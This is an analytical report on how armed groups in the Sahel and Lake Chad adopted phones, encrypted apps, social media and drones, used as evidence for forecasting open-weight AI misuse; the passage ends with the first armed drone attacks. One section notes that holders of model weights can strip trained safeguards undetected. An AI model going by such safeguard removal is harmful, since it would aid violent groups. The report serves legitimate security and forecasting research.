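# How armed groups in the Sahel and Lake Chad adopt commercial technology, and what this shows about forecasts of open-weight AI misuse

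## The armed groups, the region and how adoption is dated

The Sahel is the semi-arid belt that crosses Africa south of the Sahara. Lake Chad lies within it, where Nigeria, Niger, Chad and Cameroon meet. Insurgents have fought the Nigerian state since 2009 and the Malian state since 2012, and both wars have spread into neighbouring countries. The insurgents have since adopted technologies that civilians use every day, including encrypted messaging, camera drones, satellite internet and, most recently, AI-generated media and AI chatbots. They adopted some of these much faster than others. The dates of adoption are relevant to forecasts of how soon armed groups anywhere will exploit capable AI models that anyone can download.

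Most of the groups in this report belong to one of two rival global jihadist networks, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. About two-thirds of both networks' fighters are now in Africa, according to UN findings summarised in *The UN Monitoring Team's latest report* (2026) by FDD, a Washington think tank.

### Five armed groups

Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate, formed in Mali in 2017 through a merger. The BBC's *How an al-Qaeda offshoot became one of Africa's deadliest militant groups* lists five founding groups. Karr (2024), in *Salafi-Jihadi Areas of Operation in the Sahel*, counts four and treats the fifth, Ansar al-Islam of Burkina Faso, as a member in practice that never formally joined. JNIM's leader, Iyad Ag Ghali, is a Tuareg and a former Malian diplomat, and his deputy, Amadou Koufa, is Fulani. They set the strategy but leave local units considerable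 freedom, so one unit may use a device long before the others do. JNIM operates throughout Mali and in 11 of Burkina Faso's 13 regions, has a smaller presence in Niger, and has attacked targets in Benin, Togo and, since October 2025, Nigeria. Africanews' *UN Links UAE Ransom to Sahel Militant Expansion* (2026) puts its strength at 7,000 to 8,000 fighters, while the BBC says "several thousand". Its income comes from stolen cattle (about $770,000 in one year from a single Malian district), taxes on gold and other goods crossing its territory, and ransom. In mid-2025 the BBC described the kidnapping of foreigners as a thing of the past, but a few months later the UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) counted more than 20 foreigners abducted around Bamako and in southern Mali, and noted reports of a single payment of around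 $50 million.

Islamic State Sahel Province (ISSP) is JNIM's main jihadist rival. It began in mid-2015, when Abu al-Walid al-Sahrawi, a member of a splinter of al-Qaeda's regional branch, pledged allegiance to the Islamic State. For years the Islamic State kept his men nominally under its Nigerian affiliate, although the two groups' areas did not border each other. Nasr (2026), in *The Islamic State's Growing Footprint in the Sahel*, dates the group's status as a separate province to 2021, after French forces killed al-Sahrawi; Karr dates it to March 2022. UN documents still use an older name, Islamic State in the Greater Sahara. ISSP holds most of the countryside of Ménaka, in eastern Mali, and is active in western Niger and north-eastern Burkina Faso. It won Ménaka in 2022 and 2023 in fighting that, by Karr's account, killed over 700 Islamic State and JNIM fighters. Both groups fought on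 after these losses, a rough sign that each has many hundreds of fighters. A truce between them in 2025 broke down by the autumn. ISSP funds itself partly by taking hostages, and the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED), an independent monitor, found that it pays criminal networks to abduct people. In north-west Nigeria an allied group, Lakurawa, collects illegal taxes and rustles cattle.

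The two Lake Chad groups are the halves of what outsiders still call Boko Haram. Mohammed Yusuf led it in the early 2000s as a non-violent religious movement, and it turned to war after an uprising in July 2009 and Yusuf's extrajudicial killing. By 2014, under Abubakar Shekau, it controlled an area about the size of Belgium (Samuel 2025, *Unseen advances, quiet offensives*). It split in 2016. Jama'atu Ahlis Sunna Lidda'awati wal-Jihad (JAS) stayed with Shekau, who died in 2021 during clashes with the other half. JAS answers to no network abroad. One faction, under Bakura Doro, operates on and around the lake, and another raids Cameroon from the Mandara Mountains. Both factions live off civilians by looting food and supplies and, increasingly, by collecting ransoms. Few outsiders can enter the territory of either Lake Chad group, so headcounts are guesswork and activity is a safer gauge. JAS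 was responsible for most of the 300 or more attacks that the two groups reportedly carried out in Nigeria in the first quarter of 2025.

Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) is the half that sided with the Islamic State. It operates from the islands of Lake Chad and from Sambisa, a forest in Nigeria's Borno State that it took from JAS in 2021, and it reaches into Cameroon, Chad and Niger. Its fighters overran at least 16 Nigerian military bases in the first half of 2025, some only briefly. The Islamic State intervenes directly in its affairs. Samuel's sources, among them former fighters, said that it dissolved ISWAP's entire leadership around the end of 2020 and later approved the capture of Sambisa. ISWAP taxes the people it rules, and in October 2024 it kidnapped and executed 12 fishermen who had gone out before its revenue collectors arrived. It fights JAS for territory and helps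 ISSP. Its council has resolved to send ISSP 100 fighters, according to defectors cited in allAfrica's *Fragmented Security Allows Terrorists' Cross-Mobility Across Lake Chad and Sahel* (2026).

The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) is a mainly Tuareg separatist movement that formed in 2024 and wants an independent secular state in northern Mali. It is not jihadist, and it is only sometimes allied with JNIM. In 2012 Tuareg separatists and one of JNIM's parent groups rebelled together, and the jihadists then pushed the separatists aside. Local ceasefires followed in later years, and the two sides cooperated against ISSP from 2021. On 25 April 2026 the FLA and JNIM attacked six Malian cities together, killed the defence minister and took the northern town of Kidal. An FLA spokesman called the relationship "a form of tactical coordination" in ABC News' *What to know about the conflict in Mali* (2026).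 In allAfrica's *Can Mali's Fla-Jnim Insurgent Alliance Survive Its Internal Divisions?* (2026), Hassane Koné of the Institute for Security Studies, an African research institute, found the FLA's leaders divided over the relationship. One favours a merger with JNIM, while another wants only military coordination. Koné describes the FLA as the weaker partner and mentions former drug lords among the supporters of a merger, but does not otherwise explain how the movement is funded. The army and its Russian partners retook Kidal in early October. A month later, according to allAfrica's *Un mois après la reprise de Kidal, pourquoi l'armée n'a plus progressé* (2026), both groups' fighters were still in the region, many of them along the Algerian border, and the FLA claimed new drone strikes.

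### Conditions that shape adoption

The state is absent from much of this territory. Soldiers seized power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023, and French, UN and American forces left. In a rural zone north of Bamako, Mali's capital, Karr counted 22 clashes initiated by Malian forces in 2022, six in 2023 and nine in most of 2024. Nearly half of those after 2022 were drone strikes, with no troops on the ground. Meanwhile, JNIM collected taxes there and closed schools. A group that administers land has somewhere to store and repair equipment and train people. Nasr says the Western departure also created a de facto no-fly zone for French and American aircraft, so fewer outsiders are watching.

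A unit beyond the reach of a phone mast has little use for a messaging app but more to gain from a satellite terminal than anyone in a city. The BBC cites researchers at the Global Initiative against Transnational Organized Crime, a civil society organisation, who found that militants smuggle in terminals for Starlink, a satellite internet service, along established contraband routes.

Those routes are much older than the commercial technology. *Leaving the Sahel behind*, by Berger and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo of the Global Initiative, describes fuel and motorbikes moving through the northern parts of the coastal states, while stolen cattle and gold cross the same borders. According to the UN Security Council, JNIM's operations in north-west Niger aim chiefly to secure supply lines for weapons, ammunition and vehicles. Samuel describes ISWAP men around Lake Chad waiting for nine motorcycles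 bought in Kano, the big commercial city of northern Nigeria, and bound for the lake's islands. Older desert tracks run north through Niger to Libya, and weapons from Libyan arsenals spread into the region after 2011. A trader who can deliver a motorcycle can deliver a boxed consumer drone, so a group that wants commercial technology needs no special supply chain for it.

The global networks supply people and instructions more visibly than hardware. Nasr argues that skilled men from ISWAP filled gaps in ISSP's ranks, and sees the result in ISSP's complex attack on Niamey's international airport in January 2026. He thought ISSP's use of a suicide car bomb the following month might point to a transfer of skills. In al-Qaeda's case, the documented flow is from the affiliate to the network, with part of JNIM's big ransom reportedly going to al-Qaeda's leadership and its Middle Eastern affiliate.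 These ties affect the timing of adoption because one affiliate can pass on a technique it has already worked out, so the second may adopt it long after the product went on sale but soon after the first used it.

### Stages of adoption and the adoption lag

First use means one documented case, repeated use means a series of cases, and routine use means that the group has its own staff, training and supply for the technology. The UN Security Council's experts recorded one ISWAP drone attack in 2024 and seven between January and October 2025. These counts establish repeated use but cannot establish routine use, because they don't show whether ISWAP has its own instructors or a supply of spare parts.

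The adoption lag is the time from when a technology becomes available, or from when another armed group uses it, to the first documented use by the group being studied. The choice of starting point can change the lag by years, so a lag means little without a stated starting point.

A hypothetical case shows how the measured adoption lag depends on when outsiders record the first use. Suppose a consumer drone goes on sale in January 2015. In March 2020 a commander in an insurgent group buys one and watches an army post with it, and no outsider notices. In May 2022 soldiers find a crashed drone and leave it in a storeroom. In February 2023 the group releases a video with aerial shots, and analysts record that month as its first use. The measured lag is eight years and one month, but the true lag was five years and two months. If in 2025 a former member tells a researcher about the 2020 purchase,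 the recorded date moves back by almost three years.

Sound new evidence can only move a first use earlier. The documented date is therefore the latest date at which use can have begun, and a lag measured from a known launch date is a ceiling on the true one. (Bad evidence, such as a drone credited to the wrong group, can put the date too early.) Comparisons between groups are shakier. Write *t* for the true date of first use and *e* for the delay before anyone documents it, so that the date on record is *t* + *e*, with *e* never below zero. The recorded lag of group B behind group A is then

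(*t*_B − *t*_A) + (*e*_B − *e*_A),

and the second bracket can be positive or negative. A group under close watch will look like a pioneer, and a neglected one like a laggard, even if they started on the same day.

These delays can be long in practice. In October 2017 al-Sahrawi's fighters killed four American soldiers at Tongo-Tongo in Niger. They claimed the attack only in 2019, and Nasr notes that the Islamic State's official claims did not mention the group until that year. If the group took two years to claim an ambush that had made headlines around the world, its use of a new phone app could easily go unrecorded for longer.

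### The evidence and its biases

ACLED turns reports of violence into dated, located events, which makes it the best source for trends across countries, but it misses events that nobody reported. Its count for ISWAP, given in The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026), was 16 drone incidents since 2014, of which ten were attacks and six were surveillance or intelligence-gathering. The ten attacks are consistent with the UN's count of eight for 2024 and most of 2025. A total of six surveillance flights in about twelve years is hard to believe. Such flights kill nobody and rarely make the news, so event counts date armed use fairly well and surveillance badly.

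Think tanks compile narrower datasets, often with more detail on each incident; one covers 245 drone incidents. These datasets depend on analysts' choices. Karr's maps use ACLED data and, by their own description, "analysts' judgment", so agreement between the maps and ACLED is not independent confirmation. Counter Extremism Project's *Sahel Monitoring July 2025* (2025) builds its counts from the groups' propaganda, so they reflect what the groups want known. JNIM claimed 98 attacks that month, more than half of them in Burkina Faso and most of the others in Mali.

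The groups' own videos are useful evidence because they show the equipment. Garofalo, who monitors this material professionally, lists exaggeration, omission and propaganda bias among its limits in *JNIM* (2026). Some of the groups' claims have been largely corroborated. When ISWAP announced the vehicles it had destroyed and captured at a brigade base in Buni Gari in 2025, Nigerian military sources confirmed many of the details. It is harder to interpret a group's silence. JNIM issued no communiqué in the two days after the army entered Kidal, according to i-Sahel's *Kidal : deux jours après la reprise, la guerre des récits se poursuit* (2026), while the army spoke of consolidation and the FLA said it had chosen to withdraw.

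Seizures are the strongest proof that a group had an item, but a poor guide to when the group acquired it. They also depend on soldiers being present. Security forces ambushed the ISWAP men waiting for the Kano motorcycles after villagers reported them, but in districts the army has left, villagers have no one to report to.

Army statements are quick and specific, but commanders have reason to inflate their successes. Nigeria's military announced the death of the ISWAP leader Abu Musab al-Barnawi in 2021, but Samuel's interviewees said that he had been shot in the leg, left the country for treatment and returned around June 2022. Attribution is also unreliable. A Malian communiqué of July 2026, reproduced in aBamako's *Plusieurs bases et moyens logistiques du JNIM/FLA détruits par les FAMa* (2026), refers to a single JNIM/FLA "terrorist coalition", and Koné's article first calls the FLA al-Qaeda-affiliated,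 then explains at length why it is not. Anyone who accepts these labels will credit JNIM with the separatists' drones and may date its adoption too early.

Former members can describe purchases, training and failed attempts that were never filmed. They may also misremember, repeat hearsay, or tell an interviewer what seems useful to say, particularly while the authorities are deciding what will happen to them. Some sources date al-Barnawi's promotion within the Islamic State to 2016, but Samuel's interviewees put it in 2021. Samuel accepts 2021 because it fits the rest of al-Barnawi's career, and this is a good model for checking testimony. Interviews with former Boko Haram members matter most as evidence of chatbot use, because it leaves no wreckage to seize.

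All these sources have become scarcer in the central Sahel. Berger and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo call the area an information black hole, after military governments banned news outlets, jailed individuals and ended the UN mission in Mali. Samuel reports similar gaps around Lake Chad, where many attacks go unrecorded because access is limited. The reporting delay has therefore probably grown in the same years that satellite internet and AI tools arrived, so adoption dates are least reliable for the newest technologies.

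### Hosted and open-weight models

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, so the provider can see what users ask, refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A model's safeguards are the training, filters and account checks meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests, and a person who holds the weights can try to remove the trained safeguards without anyone knowing. Whether a model is hosted or open-weight also affects how easily researchers can date its use. The UN Security Council's experts reported in early 2026 that terrorist groups were using AI more skilfully, primarily in propaganda, but a poster or video may look much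 the same whichever kind of model produced it. A hosted provider may have logs that date the use to the minute. No provider has such logs when a group runs an open-weight model on its own computer, so the first evidence may be a captured laptop or a defector's story years later.

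## Mobile phones and encrypted messaging, 2009 to 2026

Nigeria's first networks on GSM, the standard digital mobile system, opened in August 2001, so mobile phones were already in common use when Boko Haram rose up in July 2009. In *Silencing Boko Haram*, Jacob and Akpan (2015) report that people in the north-east went from talking face to face straight to using mobile phones, with almost no landlines in between, and that low literacy led them to call rather than text. An adoption lag means little for phones, since most recruits probably brought their own, but it means more for the messaging services that came later.

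### From phone calls to messaging apps

Boko Haram at first relied on other people's outlets for publicity. In 2010 members sought recruits on Ansar al-Mujahideen, a jihadist web forum, and the group sent its videos to journalists at Agence France-Presse (AFP), according to *The “Webification” of Jihadism* (Aina and Ojo, 2023). In 2013 it set up a YouTube account and posted films of its massacres, according to *West African Militants turn to Social Media* (Zenn, 2026). It also used Twitter to advertise its growing loyalty to the Islamic State, up to Shekau's pledge of allegiance in March 2015. Within a year or two ISWAP had moved from the mainstream platforms to Telegram and less accessible forums. By 2023, Aina and Ojo found, it had switched to WhatsApp for communication "before, during and after attacks", and was also using Rocket.Chat, a smaller messaging service. Its media team still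 used walkie-talkies alongside laptops and Android phones.

These dates need some caution because Aina and Ojo worked entirely from secondary sources and contradict themselves about Ansaru, a small group that broke away from Boko Haram. They write in their introduction that Ansaru moved from Telegram to Facebook, but in their summary that it was absent from social media.

In the Sahel, JNIM inherited its media skills from its founding groups. Nsaibia (2020) explains in *Digital Dunes and Shrublands* that its media wing, al-Zallaqa, released videos and statements to a chosen network through closed, often temporary Telegram channels and left supporters to spread them. For people nearby, the Sahelian groups made rough video and audio in local languages, which circulated in closed WhatsApp groups, and handed out printed statements. ISSP operated in border areas with little or no phone signal,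 so its own videos often came out late, and before it reconnected with the Islamic State's central media in March 2019 it claimed attacks mainly through Mauritanian news outlets. Although both groups could have had the same free apps, Nsaibia attributes the difference in their media work to inherited skills and phone coverage.

WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for all its users in April 2016. Nsaibia described the local WhatsApp groups in October 2020, so the Sahelian armed groups' lag was at most four and a half years. ISWAP's was at most a little over seven, counting to Aina and Ojo's study. Both upper limits are loose, because few outsiders can see into closed chat groups. Limited internet access was probably the main constraint on adoption. *Digital Communication as a Weapon* (de Bruijn, 2025) reports that the share of people using the internet in Mali rose from 2.8 per cent in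 2012 to 35 per cent at the start of 2024. It also found that voice messages made WhatsApp usable for people who cannot read. None of these studies dates the FLA's use of any messaging service.

### What encryption hides and what it leaves exposed

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so neither the messaging company nor the phone network can read it. But the network still registers which mast a phone is using, and the company can usually tell which accounts are in contact and when. Anyone who seizes an unlocked phone can read what is stored on it, and an informant in a chat group can read everything the group receives.

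The services that analysts often call encrypted differ in what they encrypt and who controls them. WhatsApp encrypts ordinary chats end to end. Telegram does so only for an optional type of private chat, so the channels that carry jihadist media are stored on its servers, where the company can read and delete them. Anyone can install Rocket.Chat on their own server, so no company can close the accounts. In this respect it resembles an open-weight AI model, while Telegram resembles a hosted one.

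Phones still expose their users, which explains why groups that depend on them also restrict them. The Islamic State told fighters in 2016 to abandon mobile devices in the territory it held, and in October 2018 its weekly magazine ran a long warning titled "The perfect spy: mobile phones", according to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies fund (GIFCT 2026). Both warnings addressed the whole movement, not West Africa in particular. The rule around Lake Chad was harsher. HumAngle's *Blood, Betrayal, and the Fractured Caliphate* reports that fighters and residents there could face the death penalty for having a phone without permission or for listening to a transistor radio. Security cannot be the only reason, because a radio receiver does not reveal its user's position. Thousands of people have tried to escape that territory, and the ban also cut them off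 from news and from anyone who might help.

### The contest over mobile networks

Nigeria used the phone network against Boko Haram before it switched the network off. Between March 2011 and January 2012 it made every user register their SIM card, and then deactivated the unregistered ones. Jacob and Akpan credit the better intelligence that followed with the capture of several commanders. In September 2012 the group bombed phone masts in four northern states. Its spokesman said the companies "have helped security agencies to arrest and kill many of our members". His statement is better evidence than the army's claims of success, because the group had nothing to gain from admitting that phone tracking was hurting it.

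The group damaged about 150 masts in 2012. The death tolls are uncertain. For the attacks in Damaturu, the capital of Yobe State, TechCentral had one confirmation of five deaths and a hospital source who counted 15. The attackers had a motive besides revenge, since a village without a mast cannot call for soldiers during a raid. Jacob and Akpan infer that the attackers had some other means of communication in the places they cut off. According to Campbell's *Communications Further Cut in Northeastern Nigeria*, the insurgents had destroyed "many or most" of the region's masts by the time the government declared a state of emergency in May 2013.

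On 23 May 2013 the military shut down GSM service in Adamawa, Borno and Yobe states, an area the size of England with about 12 million people. It wanted to stop Boko Haram from regrouping, calling reinforcements and setting off bombs. Service returned on 12 July. Jacob and Akpan compared attacks before, during and after the shutdown, using military figures and a database kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. They also interviewed security officials and ran six focus groups with 46 residents of Adamawa.

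| Period in 2013 | Approximate length | Attacks | Attacks per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | 89 days | 52 | 4.1 |
| Shutdown | 51 days | 26 | 3.6 |
| Three months after | 92 days | 40 | 3.0 |

Attacks per week fell by about an eighth during the shutdown, then fell further after service returned. The officials read the totals as a success because attacks halved during the shutdown and rose once the phones came back, but the shutdown lasted only seven weeks, while the periods before and after it lasted three months each. The army has a stronger case on deaths, which dropped from 519 in the three months before the shutdown to 124 during it, a fall of more than half even per week.

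Even that fall may have had other causes. The state of emergency began nine days before the shutdown and brought more troops, curfews, roadblocks and air strikes. The military also counted 1,956 insurgents killed or captured during the shutdown, against 734 in the previous three months. Some of the 1,956 may not have been insurgents, since Amnesty International was accusing the security forces of arbitrary arrests and unlawful killings at the time. Jacob and Akpan argue that the shutdown also pushed Boko Haram into the Sambisa forest and turned a loose network of cells into a more centralised force. The troop surge could have done the same, and they say the state of emergency drove the group out of Maiduguri, the capital of Borno. The study is a before-and-after comparison with no unaffected region as a control, so it cannot separate the effects of the shutdown from those of the state of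 emergency.

The harm to civilians is clearer. Residents told the focus groups that they could not warn each other or find out whether relatives were safe, and several were angry that nobody had announced the shutdown. Many got round it by using internet calling, travelling to a neighbouring state to make a call or, if they were rich, buying satellite phones. One phone company lost about $5 million in call revenue in Adamawa alone. The shutdown also weakened security in one respect, because officers who had been tracking Boko Haram's calls could no longer do so while the network was off.

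Nigerian authorities also shut down mobile networks in the north-western state of Zamfara in 2021, this time against bandits, because there were too many of them to track individually. The shutdown cut off more than two million subscribers, according to HumAngle's *What Mobile Communications Shutdown Means To Zamfara Residents*. The head of Nigeria's space agency has since argued, in The Frontier's *Revealed*, that shutdowns no longer disrupt armed groups because the groups communicate by satellite.

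Both JNIM and the Malian government have cut off Boni, a town in central Mali. JNIM fighters blockaded it three times between May 2021 and March 2025. During the first siege the government reportedly shut down the state-owned operator there. Its French rival, Orange, kept going by negotiating with the armed groups, and de Bruijn thinks it probably paid them for protection. In 2023 relations worsened and jihadists destroyed Orange's mast. The government then ordered a complete internet shutdown, which left civilians unable to call or message for months. De Bruijn reports that the fighters had their own secure channels, possibly satellite-based, and were unaffected. Famine followed, and de Bruijn suggests that the isolation may have driven residents towards the jihadists for protection.

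JNIM has also attacked networks in Burkina Faso. On 14 February 2026 its fighters destroyed telecommunications infrastructure while assaulting a military base in Titao, in the north, and executed at least 34 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *Burkina Faso* (2026).

### Platform removals and official channels

Technology companies and police forces have repeatedly removed jihadist media from large platforms, but each time the official channels have moved and continued publishing. Removals pushed ISWAP off the mainstream sites in the mid-2010s. In November 2019 Europol, the European Union's police agency, led a crackdown on Telegram that prompted groups aligned with both global networks to test alternatives. Nsaibia called that move temporary, and six years later GIFCT still found Telegram to be the standard venue for militant propaganda.

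Official material now appears first on Telegram and on ChirpWire, a lightly moderated site. Supporters then copy it to X and Facebook, where the mainstream press may pick it up. Mustapha (2025), in *Nigerian Militants Increasingly Employ Digital Warfare*, describes ISWAP's raw video going from north-east Nigeria to Islamic State editors abroad, who repackage it and send it back through private Telegram accounts. Removals disrupt this centralised output most, because closing a few well-known channels interrupts everyone's supply. They are much less effective on WhatsApp, where the company cannot read the messages and copies pass from one closed group to the next.

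GIFCT's Sahel study, by the analyst Beverly Ochieng, sorted JNIM's and ISSP's 2025 output by purpose. Claims of attacks and other military news made up 51 per cent of JNIM's material and 65 per cent of ISSP's, preaching and community outreach 22 and 17 per cent, and calls to action 27 and 18 per cent. JNIM's larger share of calls to action fits a change in its audience. In March 2025 a spokesman known as Abu Hudheifa al-Bambari began to appear in video and audio messages on WhatsApp, TikTok, Facebook and X. Speaking in Bambara, the most widely used language of southern Mali, he told Malians to keep away from the military government and ordered transport operators to separate men from women and carry only veiled women. Al-Zallaqa did not distribute these messages. Ochieng thinks JNIM simply wanted to reach more people, although messages in Bambara that avoid open incitement also draw less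 scrutiny from moderators.

### The return to open platforms

In Nigeria, bandits in the north-west turned to TikTok first, and Boko Haram members followed. *Jihadists in Nigeria turn to TikTok to spread propaganda*, in The Guardian Nigeria, reports AFP's April 2025 review of 19 accounts. Men dressed as clerics showed their faces, called for violence and appeared in joint broadcasts with accounts that displayed weapons. They took questions live and received digital gifts convertible to cash. Saddiku Muhammad, a former jihadist, told AFP that groups moved partly because security forces had cracked down on Telegram and partly because young people use TikTok. ISWAP kept its more polished, top-down style.

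TikTok told AFP that it worked with Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed organisation, to detect such material, but the organisation said it had ended that work in 2024. Removals have not lasted either. In February 2026 a Boko Haram faction that had abducted women and children from Woro, a village in western Nigeria, posted a 90-second video mocking the government. The clip and the account soon vanished, but the account was posting again by June, as allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports.

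It is often unclear who runs these accounts. Zenn describes a user who praised both Bakura Doro and ISWAP in May 2025. Because the two are enemies, the user may have been a general admirer of jihadists rather than a member of any group. A video from June 2025 is stronger evidence, because it shows a Boko Haram member whipping a fisherman on Lake Chad for breaking the group's rules. In Mali and its neighbours, JNIM members have opened TikTok channels where they debate the group's rule with civilians.

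The potential audience is large. Mustapha cites a figure of 24 million TikTok users in Nigeria in 2024, and almost a fifth of Malian adults regularly used social media at the start of 2025, according to de Bruijn. These figures do not show how many people watch jihadist accounts. The best-known count found 20 accounts supporting the Islamic State, with over a million views between them, but it was not specific to West Africa.

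Evidence on recruitment is weaker still. Muhammad, a defector, told AFP that the TikTok effort was "paying off", but he gave no numbers and may not know what has happened since he left. Ochieng doubts that online propaganda is the decisive factor in recruitment in the Sahel. Much of the region has limited internet access, and it has not seen attacks by lone, self-radicalised individuals like those in Europe that researchers link to Islamic State media. JNIM and ISSP grow by absorbing communities in places they already reach on foot or by motorcycle. The evidence on fundraising is better. Nigeria's Financial Intelligence Unit found people abroad soliciting donations of $50 to $500 through Telegram and Instagram under the guise of humanitarian or educational appeals, according to the lawyer and analyst Bulama Bukarti in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

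Open platforms also expose their users. In December 2025 Nigerian forces arrested Abubakar Usman, a notorious bandit, apparently after noticing photographs he had posted of himself with weapons and cash.

### Messaging for command

Any survey of what armed groups post will overstate the share of their messaging that is propaganda, because orders are not meant to be public. There is decent evidence that Boko Haram coordinated attacks by phone before 2013. A Nigerian colonel told Jacob and Akpan that the army had tracked calls before attacks, with commanders summoning members from several camps to one town. A director of the State Security Service gave a similar account. Both men were defending the phone shutdown, but Boko Haram's complaint about the phone companies supports their main point.

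The evidence on encrypted apps is weaker. In Aina and Ojo's study, the phrase "before, during and after attacks" covers warnings and claims of responsibility as well as coordination, and the study quotes no intercepted order. In September 2025 the Nigerian Army announced that it had broken up a Boko Haram cell that was planning attacks in Borno over encrypted apps. This claim is specific but rests on the army's word. At a training conference in October 2026, Nigeria's national security adviser and the African Union's counter-terrorism centre warned that groups were using social media and other new technologies to coordinate attacks (allAfrica, 2026). Such warnings are better evidence of official concern than of how any attack was run.

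*ISWAP's use of tech could prolong Lake Chad Basin violence*, from the Institute for Security Studies, cites former members and others with inside knowledge, who said that the group had several vehicles fitted with internet access and that its media team took one when it accompanied fighters. The others were presumably for commanders, who would have had little reason to keep mobile internet only for publicity.

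In March 2026, after a year-long investigation, Guinea announced that it had dismantled a suspected JNIM cell near the Malian border whose members had used WhatsApp to help finance the group. Officials have not published the messages, so outsiders cannot tell whether the suspects were only raising money or also taking orders from a unit across the border.

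## From surveillance drones to the first armed drones, up to 2024

### Filming and scouting before 2024

The earliest report of insurgent interest in drones around Lake Chad concerns an exchange in 2014, when Boko Haram reportedly sent the Islamic State a photograph of a crashed Cameroonian army drone and received instructions on how to use it. Morais Figueiredo (2024) describes this in *The Use of Uncrewed Aerial Systems by Non-State Armed Groups*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, citing the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. Ojo (2025), in *Techno-Caliphate or Terror from the Sky*, describes what is probably the same exchange, dates it to October 2014 and says the reply came as videos. Both name ISWAP as the group that asked, although ISWAP did not exist until 2016. Morais Figueiredo also writes that the group has reportedly flown drones since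 2014, but neither author describes a flight from that year. The exchange is evidence that the group was interested in drones and in contact with the Islamic State in Syria, but it does not show that the group was flying drones by then.

The Nigerian army confirmed this four years later in *Nigerian Army Confirms Boko Haram's Use of Drones and Foreign Fighters* (Usman, 2018). The statement, made on behalf of the army chief, reported "increased use of drones against our defensive positions" over the previous two to three months. The next day, President Muhammadu Buhari called the extremists' surveillance drones a "critical factor" in a run of deadly attacks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nigerian leader says Islamic extremists are using drones for the first time*. New America, a Washington think tank, thought this was the first confirmed use of drones by an extremist group in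 Africa.

The two announcements are hardly independent, since the casualty figures published with Buhari's remarks, 39 soldiers killed and 43 wounded that month, are exactly the sum of those in the army's statement. The army had also just lost 23 men at a base near Metele, and citing enemy drones helped it explain the defeat. Still, the phrase "increased use" implies earlier flights. Neither announcement mentioned armed drones. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) dates the earliest reports of ISWAP's drone scouting to 2020 and does not discuss the 2018 statements.

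The evidence is much better for 2022. Early that year ISWAP reportedly used a drone to watch a multinational force's base in north-eastern Nigeria and correct its mortar fire. It also released aerial footage. ADF, a magazine published by US Africa Command, describes footage of military camps and vehicles that ISWAP said it had filmed while spying on Nigerian and multinational troops. The Institute for Security Studies' *Drones as weapons* describes a 2022 video of ISWAP's own training camp. These could be two videos, or one video described differently. Either way, the footage shows that ISWAP had a working camera drone and someone who could fly it, but the only evidence that it filmed the military camps while spying on them is its own claim.

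Observers on the other side partly corroborate this. In July 2022 ISWAP's drones appeared over a Nigerian government position shortly before an ambush, and ACLED data link a surveillance flight that month to an attack that killed five members of a government-backed militia. Ojo dates a drone-assisted ambush of an army convoy to June, which may be the same event or a different one. None of these flights is in ACLED's tally of 16 ISWAP drone incidents. The Guardian described that tally as starting in 2014, but according to ACLED's own comment it starts in 2024, so its six surveillance flights cover about two years, not twelve.

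In the Sahel, JNIM released a video in 2018 with drone footage of its camps and raids. It allegedly also scouted a UN camp in Timbuktu from the air before attacking it that year. UN peacekeepers in Mali often saw drones over their bases, sometimes before an attack, but could not tell who was flying them. In August 2022, ISSP reportedly used drones to gather intelligence and direct other weapons in an assault on a Malian base at Tessit that killed 42 soldiers and wounded 22. This account comes largely from the Malian army, which, like Nigeria's army, was explaining a heavy defeat.

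Morais Figueiredo's dataset of drone incidents across Africa from January 2018 to June 2023 shows the same pattern. Surveillance and reconnaissance account for 43 per cent of incidents and direct or indirect strikes for 11 per cent, while the purpose of 26 per cent is unknown. Her data also include private military companies such as Russia's Wagner Group, so insurgents did not carry out all of the strikes.

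### The precedent in Iraq

The Islamic State attacked with commercial drones in Iraq years before ISWAP released its 2022 video. In October 2016 Kurdish fighters shot down a small drone and took it back to their post, where it exploded and killed two of them. During the battle for Mosul, which ended in July 2017, the Islamic State dropped small explosives on Iraqi troops from commercial quadcopters and used drones to guide suicide bombers to their targets.

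Dass stresses that the Islamic State held a large territory in Iraq and Syria where it could experiment. He sees a similar opportunity, on a smaller scale, in the areas where JNIM, ISWAP and the FLA hold influence. The battle of Mosul showed every armed group with an internet connection that an ordinary camera drone could be used as a weapon. ISWAP was best placed to learn from this, because it belonged to the Islamic State's network and had been in contact with Syria before the battle began. In 2022 African states were also confiscating Islamic State manuals on drone attacks. Yet JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate and an enemy of the Islamic State, was the first group in West Africa known to have attacked with a drone.

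### The first armed attacks

| Date | Group | Target and place | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | JNIM | Dogon militia, Bandiagara area, central Mali | None killed |
| January 2024 | JNIM | Army detachment, Sollé, Burkina Faso | No figure |
| July 2024 | FLA's predecessor | Malian and Wagner forces, Tinzaouaten, northern Mali | No figure for drones alone |
| 24 December 2024 | ISWAP | Army base, Wajiroko, north-eastern Nigeria | At least five soldiers injured, none killed |

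*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) describes JNIM's September 2023 attack on Dan Na Ambassagou, a Dogon self-defence militia, as the first documented drone strike by an armed group in the region. An earlier paper by the same analysts, *Countering JNIM’s Drone Proliferation in the Sahel* (Milnes and Lyammouri, 2025), lists the attack as confirmed, with two explosive devices and no deaths. Morais Figueiredo, whose study came out only four months after the attack, mentions unverified reports of two crude, failed attempts that month, but in connection with JNIM's war against ISSP, which would imply a different target. The accounts probably describe the same incident, since two devices that killed nobody could have been reported as two failed attempts. The month is therefore fairly secure, and the Dogon militia is the likelier target because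 the Institute for Security Studies' *Sahel militants turn civilian drones into deadly weapons* also names it.

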